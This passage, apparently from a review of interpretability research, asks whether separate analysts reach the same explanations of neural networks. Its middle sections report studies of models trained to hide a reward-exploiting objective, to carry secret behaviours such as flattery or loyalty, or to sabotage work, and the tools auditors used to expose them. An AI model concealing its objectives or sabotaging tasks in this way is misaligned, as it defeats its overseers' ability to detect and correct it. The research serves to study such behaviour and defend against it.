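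The team then found such maps in practice. They took an algorithm for IOI whose one intermediate step records the order of the names, and trained maps to align it with Pythia models. With flexible maps, the alignment was perfect or nearly perfect even in untrained models with random weights. Alignment also worked in small trained models that never learn the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

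With linear maps, the score in the largest of these models rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The test is therefore informative only because the maps are assumed to be linear. If networks store information along directions, a high score with a linear map is evidence about the network, because the map is too simple to solve the task itself. But if a network might store something nonlinearly, a linear map could miss it, while a flexible map could appear to find it even if it wasn't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and researchers who use probes have faced it for years. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit they can't formally justify this. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

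Sutter is also first author of *Parasite Features*, which shows that linearity is not a complete safeguard. The researchers looked for the step in two-digit addition that carries a one. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so the model should carry. Replacing this step's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had failed to find such a step in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map, which stretches and skews two of the rotated coordinates, worked well.

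When the researchers examined those two dimensions, however, they found two unrelated directions that the map had joined together. One separates problems that require a carry from problems that don't, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other components might have compensated. The researchers even made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have and a competent model shouldn't follow. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce such false features.

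This problem is separate from the one Méloux and colleagues raised. Even if an algorithm aligned with a network in only one way, the alignment might be spurious, so a unique explanation could still be wrong.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only means that some mapping exists between physical states and the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. Philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the object's causes and effects to match the program's. The theorem suggests that this is not enough. The paper accepts that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but argues that few of them explain anything, because a good explanation should let us predict what the system will do in new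 circumstances.

The paper's example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child is really comparing "same" with "different", the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows. A contrived mapping between algorithm and brain gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard, because the flexible maps they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names not seen in training. However, the same maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so generalisation is an imperfect test unless it changes something that the true mechanism would ignore.

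### Asking whether two networks share an explanation

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing an explanation and ask only whether two networks have the same one. Since one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation many circuits, they argue that it makes little sense to compare single pairs. They compare sets instead. The distance between interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ is

$$d(A_1,A_2)=d_H\big(\text{networks that implement }A_1,\ \text{networks that implement }A_2\big)$$

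where $d_H$, the Hausdorff distance, is the furthest that any network in one set lies from its nearest counterpart in the other. If the sets coincide, the distance is zero and the interpretations are equivalent.

No one can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so their practical test, called Congruity, uses samples:

1. Find components that do not matter for the task, and alter them to create variants of each network. The variants should still work in the same way.
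2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first two have more similar activations to each other than to the third, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat with the roles of the networks reversed, and do this for many samples.

Variants of the same network should be closer in about half of the checks if the networks share an interpretation, and in nearly all of them if they don't. Each round has two checks. If $s$ is the number of checks in which variants of the same network were closer and $n$ is the number of rounds, the score is $1-|s/n-1|$, which is near 1 for a shared interpretation and near 0 for different ones.

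To see whether the test works, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also partly indicated how closely related two algorithms were.

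On IOI, the scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier reports that each family has its own circuit, but two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. The result also partly depends on those earlier reports, because the list of components that supposedly don't matter came from them. Models in one family could also have similar activations for reasons unrelated to IOI, such as shared training data.

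Congruity compares networks, not written explanations, so it cannot directly settle a dispute between two analysts. If both analysts studied the same weights, it would compare a network with itself. It could be adapted in two ways, though Sun and Toneva tried neither on a real dispute. One could use each analyst's list of irrelevant components to create a separate set of variants. If the test could tell the two sets apart, the analysts would disagree about something that affects the activations. Alternatively, one could write both explanations as programs, turn them into transformers, and compare those.

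Even then, the answer would depend on what the analysts choose to vary. Sun and Toneva say the interventions alone determine the level at which the test compares interpretations. Their theory also gives weaker guarantees for vague interpretations, which a wide range of networks implement. In the extreme case Sutter and colleagues describe, where any map is allowed, every network implements every interpretation, so there is nothing to compare. The test also can't show which of two different explanations is right, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity Méloux and colleagues found.

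### The comparison with physics

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this ambiguity as underdetermination, a familiar concept in the philosophy of science. A theory is underdetermined if incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Scientists then need further assumptions to choose between them, though pragmatists can accept the ambiguity.

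Méloux and colleagues' comparison with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics best suits explanations that differ only in their labels. The Lagrangian version describes a system by positions and velocities and the Hamiltonian version by positions and momenta, and in ordinary cases physicists can translate one exactly into the other. Analysts can do the same with the OR and NOR descriptions of a neuron, but not with the two XOR algorithms, which group the inputs differently.

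The two versions of mechanics also agree about every possible experiment, whereas explanations of a network have usually agreed only on the experiments that someone has run. In the invented XOR network, both pairs of neurons have a perfect circuit score, but switching off one pair shows that the other still works. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a region in its motor cortex are active. Recordings of this activity were consistent with each half working alone, backing up the other, or depending on it. When researchers then briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. This suggested that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

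Analysts of neural networks are better placed than physicists or neuroscientists to choose between explanations that fit the same evidence. They can read every weight, repeat an experiment exactly and intervene on any neuron. They can also train the network further and see which explanation predicts how it changes. Nobody can run every possible experiment on a large model, so some of these choices will stay unsettled for practical reasons, but this is a weaker kind of underdetermination than the one in physics.

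## What happens when analysts work without knowing the answer

In most of the cases so far, the second team had read the first team's explanation before starting work. Knowing the explanation helps a team design sharper tests, but it also influences what the team looks for. Stander and colleagues rejected the account they had read, so their conclusion can't be attributed to imitation. But when a later team agrees with an earlier one, readers can't tell how much the earlier paper influenced it. The two attempts to find board features in Othello models with SAEs are a rare exception, because neither group knew the other's result.

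Researchers have recently tested analysts who did not know the answer, mostly by planting one in a network first. They have also begun to use AI agents as second analysts, although some of these agents had learned the published answers during training.

### The auditing game

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a blind "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human preferences during training. They invented 52 biases for these graders, such as favoring chocolate in recipes where it does not belong, and taught the model about them. They also trained it to hide its objective when asked.

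Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

This result is better evidence than most agreement in the field, because no team could have taken the answer from a paper and the organisers knew the answer. It does not show that access to the weights made the difference, since the successful teams also had training data, and the organisers had taught the model its biases through documents that described them. A team with the weights but no data would have helped to separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

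Anthropic's researchers described several ways to expose the objective. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant, and it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the objective that were active even when the question was harmless.

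A team could win by stating only the model's objective, so the three teams could have agreed on it while holding different views of the mechanism.

### Playing the game again

A human auditor can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, used AI agents instead, since every copy of an agent can start from the same state. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

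A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. The researchers developed the agents on this same game, so these rates may not hold for other games.

Outsiders could not examine the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the same documents about biases. They replaced the later stages of training with a simpler method that showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to favor the one that exploited more biases. The new model learned to exploit the biases, including some that this stage left out, and it hid its objective under automated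 questioning.

The model carried over better than the methods for exposing it:

| Method | Original Claude model | Llama replication |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model write the user's next message | Revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Have the model complete a text about the assistant | 11.4% | Near zero |
| Look for SAE features linked to the objective | Found some, using an SAE trained on the documents too | Found one, using a standard SAE |

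Both text-based methods worked on the Llama model until its final training, which taught it not to confess. This training carried over from the assistant's role to other roles more in Llama than in Claude. The two models have different weights, so the methods' failure on Llama does not contradict their earlier success on Claude.

The SAE feature was active when the Llama model mentioned a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have little in common except that they were all among the invented biases. The feature was also active on the documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama model it responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and did not run a new game.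 They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer.

### How the planting affects the result

Some of the same researchers then built a much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught each behaviour to four models, two using example conversations and two using documents describing it. In each pair, one model got stronger training against confessing than the other.

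An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
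| Starting the model's reply for it, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in this test used only the model's output. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

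This seems to conflict with the auditing game, where interpretability tools were key to success. One possible reason is that the model in the game had also learned its hidden goal from documents. In AuditBench, such models were the easiest to investigate, and the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of them. The way researchers plant a behaviour therefore affects both how often analysts find it and which tools seem useful. It is hard to predict from these results how often analysts would find a goal that a model picked up in ordinary training.

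A tool's usefulness also depended on who was using it. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. The agent might rarely use the tool, fail to tell the clue from noise, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore easily have given different answers.

If analysts know that a model has a secret, a study cannot measure how often they raise false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for false alarms by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, sorted all five correctly within two hours, using reports and transcripts that an automated tester had produced. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five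 right one time in 32. Only one of the saboteurs stood out in the tester's own summaries and scores, because the revealing examples were lost among thousands of others. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, and the evidence against them came from their behaviour, so the result does not show whether analysts can find a mechanism without help.

### A planted rule that the network did not learn

Stephen Casper's challenges for interpretability researchers came closer to testing explanations of mechanisms. Casper published two trained networks, a convolutional network (a design used mainly for images) and a transformer. For each, solvers had to recover the rule used to label the training data and explain how the network worked. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, part of the aim was to try interpretability methods on a problem that had not been chosen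 to suit them.

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, and Marius Hobbhahn worked together on both challenges during a hackathon. They found the rule behind the convolutional network, and their solution was confirmed correct. Their write-up, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, also tests the explanation with interventions and causal scrubbing.

The second part of the write-up explains how the transformer assigns its labels but does not give the original rule. According to the write-up, the network never learned this rule, so nobody could feasibly recover it from the network. Casper still counted the challenge as solved.

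The organiser of a blind test can therefore have the wrong answer key. A labelling rule determines which outputs the network is trained to give, but the network may produce all or most of them by another procedure. A marker who insisted on the original rule would have failed a team that had described the network accurately. Benchmarks that build a known circuit into the network's weights reduce this risk.

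The same two people produced both solutions, so the challenges show that analysts can explain an unfamiliar small network, but not that a second team would have explained it the same way.

### Five organisations and one method

An attribution graph maps how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Anthropic used such graphs to find the two pathways for addition in Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint post replicating and extending this work. Lin (2025) announced the post in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, along with open-source software for tracing circuits and open-source cross-layer transcoders, the sparse models that supply the graphs' features.

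With these tools, people outside Anthropic can try the method on models that anyone can download. In the joint post, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, because the mechanisms of AI models, like those of organisms, arise without anyone designing them.

The collaboration is weaker evidence that separate analysts would agree. The organisations used a shared method and wrote up the results together, so they could have settled any differences before publication. A stronger test would be to give several laboratories the same graph without its labels and compare their interpretations.

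### AI agents re-explain six circuits

With AI agents, getting a second opinion on a circuit takes much less work. Haklay and colleagues used the agent that had questioned the label of a head in Pythia to re-explain six circuits from published papers. Two were the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects and track which object is in which box.

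The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the circuits' components and 20 example prompts, and only had to work out what each component did. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and translate a component's output into the words it promoted. It proposed hypotheses, tested them with new prompts it wrote, and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

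Another model, GPT-5, compared the results with the published explanations. Agreement was fairly high on most tasks but rarely complete. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, did about as well.

The scoring made agreement easier to reach. GPT-5 had to match each agent's explanation to one of the roles in the original paper, and could not mark it as matching none of them. The papers described only two to seven roles per circuit. With two roles, an explanation that fitted neither could count as correct half the time.

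The method also treated the published labels as correct, though some were wrong. For example, the agent's doubts about Pythia's "previous-token head" would have counted as a mistake, even though that head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

That figure does not quite refute the original label. Researchers had given the head this role in IOI sentences, where it might behave more consistently than in other text. A head that picked tokens at random from a long text would choose the previous one far less than 42% of the time. The head clearly tends to choose the previous token, but "previous-token head" suggests that it does nothing else. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also did not consistently match their published roles.

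### Checking the groups without the papers

To avoid relying on human labels, Haklay and colleagues also measured whether the heads in a group are interchangeable. They swapped part of the weights of two heads and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the swap should make little difference. They calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. The score is high when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with heads in other groups, and negative when the reverse is true.

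| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than the agent's average in all five circuits, and much higher than random groups. This is new evidence for the human analyses, because the test doesn't use their descriptions. In the colours circuit, however, the published groups score barely above zero. The agent's best runs score higher than the published groups in three circuits, but picking the best of 15 attempts overstates the agent's usual performance.

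The test is rough. Two heads in different layers might do the same job on information that arrives in different forms, and swapping them would still cause damage. The test also assesses only which heads belong together, not whether anyone has described their job correctly.

### Why memorised papers spoil independence

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, and it listed the heads by number and described their roles. The list was nearly right, but it included five duplicate-token heads instead of three. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

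If a model has learned a paper's conclusion, its agreement with the paper may add no new evidence, because the model may be repeating what the paper says. A person who has read the paper poses the same problem, but can at least say so. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, though one described a head as following a "name mover" pattern. It also did not reproduce the published account perfectly, so an imperfect match does not prove that an agent worked the answer out for itself.

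The researchers tried to measure how much Claude relied on memory by mixing random noise into the experimental results. If Claude had relied entirely on memory, its score would have stayed the same however much noise they added. The score fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was at least partly using the results. Below that level the score hardly changed, either because Claude was filling the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

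Choosing a less famous circuit does not entirely solve the problem. Claude did not appear to remember the paper on tracking objects in boxes, but it could still guess an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments. Only a few kinds of explanation are common in this field, so a well-read analyst, human or AI, can often guess which one applies.

### Agents that see the claim or the code

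Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, withheld more of the original work. (This is Mengru Wang, not the Wang of the IOI or Mamba studies.) They chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave AI systems only the central claim of each. The systems could not open the paper or its code, and had to design and run their own experiments. Three human experts scored the results:

| Aspect of the work | Score for Mechanist |
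|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiments | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower, and an earlier system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower. Two AI judges ranked the systems in the same order.

These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of findings that replicated. A system could earn full marks for a result that differed from the paper's if it plausibly explained the discrepancy. The scores also varied by topic, and Mechanist scored only 67.4% on safety.

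The systems also knew what answer to expect, because they were given the claim. Withholding the paper kept them from copying its method, which makes this a better test than rerunning the original code. But to find out whether an analyst would reach the same conclusion independently, the researchers would have to provide only the network and the question.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks finished research. They tested it on 30 projects: ten AI replications of published work, ten AI investigations of open questions, and ten sets of code by human researchers. The agent read the code, reran the experiments and tested the findings on new models or data. It had no access to the original report while rerunning a project, so it could not copy the reported numbers.

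Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many failures were mundane, such as missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and did not mean the conclusion was false. Others affected the results. In one project on acronyms, an AI researcher who had used only some of the examples reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72.

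Human experts worked through the same projects with the same checklist as the agent, so the study is also a small comparison of analysts. The humans found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. Fewer than half of the 138 failures were found by both, but overall agreement was above 80% because most checks had an uncontroversial result. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project, so the study can't show how much two humans would have differed.

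### Many analysts, one dataset

Other sciences have measured disagreement between analysts by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In one study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 of them found significant evidence that they do. When 73 teams tested a single hypothesis about immigration and social policy, they disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about a market, and their estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

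AI analysts have made such studies much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. They used four language models and five sets of instructions, ranging from sceptical to openly looking for support. Even among the 67% of analyses that passed a check for errors, the conclusions varied widely. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most eager instructions than with the most sceptical. In early trials, some analysts recalled the published result on referees instead of analysing the data, much as Claude could have done with the IOI circuit.

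Often a single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents six questions like those in the finance study. When the agents estimated the trend in trading volume, the middle half of their answers covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Some agents had measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and within each group that range was at most 0.25 points. The two groups were answering different questions, as analysts do when one ablates with zeros and another with averages.

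Gao and Xiao also tested what makes analysts converge. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the disagreement, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports removed most of it, mainly because the agents copied those reports. This is another reason to discount agreement among interpretability researchers who trained on the same famous circuits.

Expectations can influence a result without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned some agents the belief that immigration increased support for the welfare state and others the opposite belief. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

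The agents' first attempts gave nearly the same results whatever their beliefs. The results diverged as each group chose what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose which of its 100 models to report. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the final reports passed an AI review, and most human experts approved 31 of the 40 they examined. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell how selective the search was. The same can be true of an interpretability paper, whose authors may have tried many prompts, layers and probes before settling on the ones they describe.

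### A many-analyst study of one network

None of these studies had many teams explain the mechanism of one network. The auditing game came closest, but its teams had to find a goal rather than the computation behind it. A study that had teams explain the mechanism would need to address the problems the existing tests have exposed.

The organisers could begin with three kinds of network: one trained in the usual way on a task that no paper has covered, one with a known circuit built into its weights, and one with random weights. The network with the known circuit would test whether the teams can find the correct explanation, and the trained network would test whether they agree when nobody knows it. The random network would serve the same purpose as Miao's shuffled data. If a team found a convincing mechanism in it, that team's tests would be too easy to pass.

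At least 20 teams could take part, including people who have never taken the field's standard courses. AI agents could provide many more analyses, but the agents should come from several developers. Gao and Xiao found that each model has its own stable preferences and that, as a group, the agents explored a narrower range of methods than human analysts. The agents would also need to work in isolation, since some agents in Gao and Xiao's trial runs found and copied the work of others.

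Half the teams would choose their own methods, and the other half would all use the same prompts, ablation and score. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of method from the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised.

Before seeing anyone else's work, each team would submit a list of components, a role for each one, an algorithm written as a program, and predictions. The predictions should cover interventions as well as new inputs, because rival explanations of a network often agree about its ordinary outputs. Teams would also log everything they tried, so that readers could see how they arrived at their final account.

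The organisers would have to compare the lists of components with what chance would produce. Suppose that two teams each chose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random. They would share, on average,

$$\frac{26\times 26}{144}\approx 4.7$$

heads, or about 10% of all the heads that either had chosen. Real teams would share more than this even without understanding the network, because standard tools tend to pick out the same conspicuous heads. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between lists made by running those tools automatically.

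The organisers could compare the algorithms by turning the programs into transformers and applying Sun and Toneva's test for shared interpretations. They could then run the interventions on which the teams' predictions differed. The teams should read one another's explanations and revise their own only after these tests. The revised explanations might well be better, but any agreement between them would no longer be independent.

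## How replication is done and what standards have been proposed

Nobody has yet organised a study like that. Instead, people retest published claims one at a time, often cheaply. Anyone can download GPT-2 small or Othello-GPT, TransformerLens handles much of the programming, and many authors release their code. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, estimates that running an experiment on a new model costs between $0 and $5,000 once the group has working code for it.

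Getting working code is harder. The group ran into incomplete code, code whose settings differed from the paper's, and papers with no public code. Bai and colleagues found similar problems when their AI agent reran research code.

Rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. Someone who rewrites the experiment from the paper's description is more likely to notice a bug or an odd design choice, but this takes much longer and earns little credit. One of the researchers who tested the 87% figure reported for the IOI circuit has said that reimplementing other people's experiments was worthwhile mostly because it also produced a software library.

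### Results in comments and threads

Many retests never become papers. Lan and colleagues describe one that a researcher posted as a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research appears. The researcher tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and found that it recovered only a fraction of the model's original logit difference, a much less favorable result than 87%, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the papers would have missed this test of one of the field's best-known circuits.

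Another of their examples is a discussion on X about a 2025 paper reporting that SAEs find interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights. Samuel Marks, who had led the auditing game, replied that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times".

Anthropic has published commentaries by outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, on some of its own findings. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of these findings on an open-weight model. Publishing it makes the replication easier to find for readers of the original work.

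### The argument over missing replications

Second Look grew out of a complaint on LessWrong. Its future founder wrote that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one popular paper was mostly false and looked good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. Readers asked which paper, but the founder was not comfortable naming it. One reader offered $500 for a replication, half of it payable only if the paper failed. Another objected that they could learn nothing from a complaint without examples.

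*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the plan for the new group, compares searching for "bad" papers to searching for haunted houses, because an investigator given that task will always come back with a story. According to the plan, influential papers are rarely simply wrong, and the more common problem is that a result is true but incomplete. The group would therefore implement each paper from scratch, then check its baselines, its statistics, and whether the effect occurs in more than one model.

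A commenter still wanted a specific case from the past five years in which an early replication would have saved other researchers' time. The example given in reply was Redwood Research's "High-stakes alignment via adversarial training". The researchers had already admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading, which made it a safe example but weak evidence that the field needs outside replicators.

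Interpretability has better examples, such as the matrix account of permutations and the "previous-token head" in Pythia. They fit the plan's description because much of each original account held up. It is harder to show that they wasted anyone's time, which is what the sceptic asked about.

Other commenters suspected that AI companies already replicate the results they rely on, and that any finding attracts scrutiny once it becomes important. The founder doubted that companies do much replication and pointed out that outsiders would not see the results anyway. Scrutiny that waits until a finding is important comes after other people have built on it.

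### What Second Look has found so far

The group ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2026. It lists six kinds of experiment as candidates for regular reruns, but only one measures a model's internal activations and none re-examines a circuit. Its work so far therefore provides little evidence about disagreements like those over permutations or IOI.

The exception is a retest of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). That paper, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, studied whether models can detect and control their own internal states. In one experiment, Lindsey told a Claude model to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "mirrors", and measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the direction that represents the word. They aligned more closely when the model was told to think about the word.

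*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in all 14 open models the fellows tested, with sizes from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The fellows used Lindsey's words and sentences, but for the layer-by-layer results they compared the similarity with the range they measured for unrelated words, a stricter baseline than Lindsey's baseline of zero. When the models were told not to think of the word, the similarity stayed near this stricter baseline, though often slightly above it.

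The retest supports the measurement but makes it less likely that the models are reflecting on their own thoughts. Even a model with 270 million parameters shows the effect, and larger models show no clear advantage, so the effect probably does not require such reflection. The fellows suspect that the instruction marks the coming sentence as something for attention heads to focus on, as Lindsey had also proposed. They did not look for those heads, and they tested too few models in each family to rule out a trend with size.

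Other people have retested a different experiment from the same paper, in which researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* varied the strength and layer of the injection and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion. The post cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept. Replication may therefore depend on whether the model also has to name the concept.

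*Introspection or confusion?* easily reproduces the effect in small models but attributes it to noise. A disturbed model might be more likely to say yes to any question, including one about injected thoughts. An experimenter can check this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. In at least one larger open model, the disturbance affected the answers to such questions less, so confusion may not fully explain the effect. All of these retests used open models, so none can show that Lindsey was wrong about Claude.

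The fellowship's other results concern what models write while they reason. Dhoot confirmed in 11 models from six families that models rarely follow a hint secretly when using it requires real computation. Dhoot also excluded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the original models, could not reliably answer without such hints. This reduced the model's rate of following them by about half, which a rerun of the original code would not have shown.

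Redwood Research's automated system was less successful with a related paper and could not reproduce its published figures for the model DeepSeek-R1. The paper did not include the exact prompt for the AI judge that decided whether a model admitted using a hint, so the researchers wrote their own. With an older judge model, they came close to the original figure for honesty. They did not find out why R1 followed incorrect hints much less often in their tests than the paper had reported.

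### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could attach a criticism, a failed attempt or a replication to a paper, or even to a single plot. The causal-scrubbing numbers for IOI could have appeared there next to the 87%, and readers of either account of permutations could have found the other. The platform would not have resolved the conflict between those two accounts. Researchers needed new mathematics to combine them, and compact proofs to show how many networks the combined account still did not explain.

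The discussions would also produce shared guidelines. Lan and colleagues illustrate these with an invented study of a model that reads descriptions of patients and labels some of them "urgent". The study ranks the model's components by how much they raise the probability of that label. Suppose patching one component changes the probabilities like this:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.2 | 0.4 |
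| Not urgent | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the two labels are still equally likely. The logit difference is zero both times, so the component does not help tell urgent cases from others. In Lan's example, the auditors recalculate the results with logit differences and reject the study's central claim.

Following the same guideline would have revealed the negative name mover that Zhang and Nanda missed when they measured probabilities. Probabilities are still a reasonable measure for someone who wants to know what makes the model produce a label at all, so a good guideline would not ban them but would require analysts to choose a score that fits their claim.

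Lan and colleagues also want a record of what each claim depends on, down to individual experiments and assumptions. If one of these turns out to be false, everyone following the claims built on it would get an alert. For example, such a record could have attached Miller's warning about mismatched ablations to the scores that Conmy's team gave its automated circuit search. Lan's team suggests that software could also estimate how credible each claim is, using weights chosen by researchers or AI agents. The team intends these estimates only as suggestions for people to check.

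### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, for form's sake, asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested a great many spots without allowing for the number of tests. If each of $n$ independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

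$$1-0.95^n$$

which is already 99.4% for 100 tests. A standard correction for multiple tests removes the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and Giada Dirupo, argues that interpretability needs the same kind of test. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

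Correcting for multiple tests would deal with the correlations, but the probe is a harder case because its success is not just luck. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers tend to go with praise. An analyst can detect this by running the same probe on the trained network and on random copies of it, and can then report only the difference. The researchers found that this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

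Some interpretability studies have run this kind of test all along. Li and colleagues' nonlinear Othello probe passed it, but the "position" direction in GPT-2 small's MLP and Sutter's flexible alignment maps failed.

The best comparison is often a network that works well but cannot contain the proposed mechanism. A random network is not always a strict enough test. Because it cannot do the task, it would not have reproduced the results of Stander's interventions, and the coset account would have passed. Wilson Wu's networks for addition modulo 53, which cannot contain the coset mechanism, did reproduce those results and so revealed the weakness.

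### Explanations as estimates

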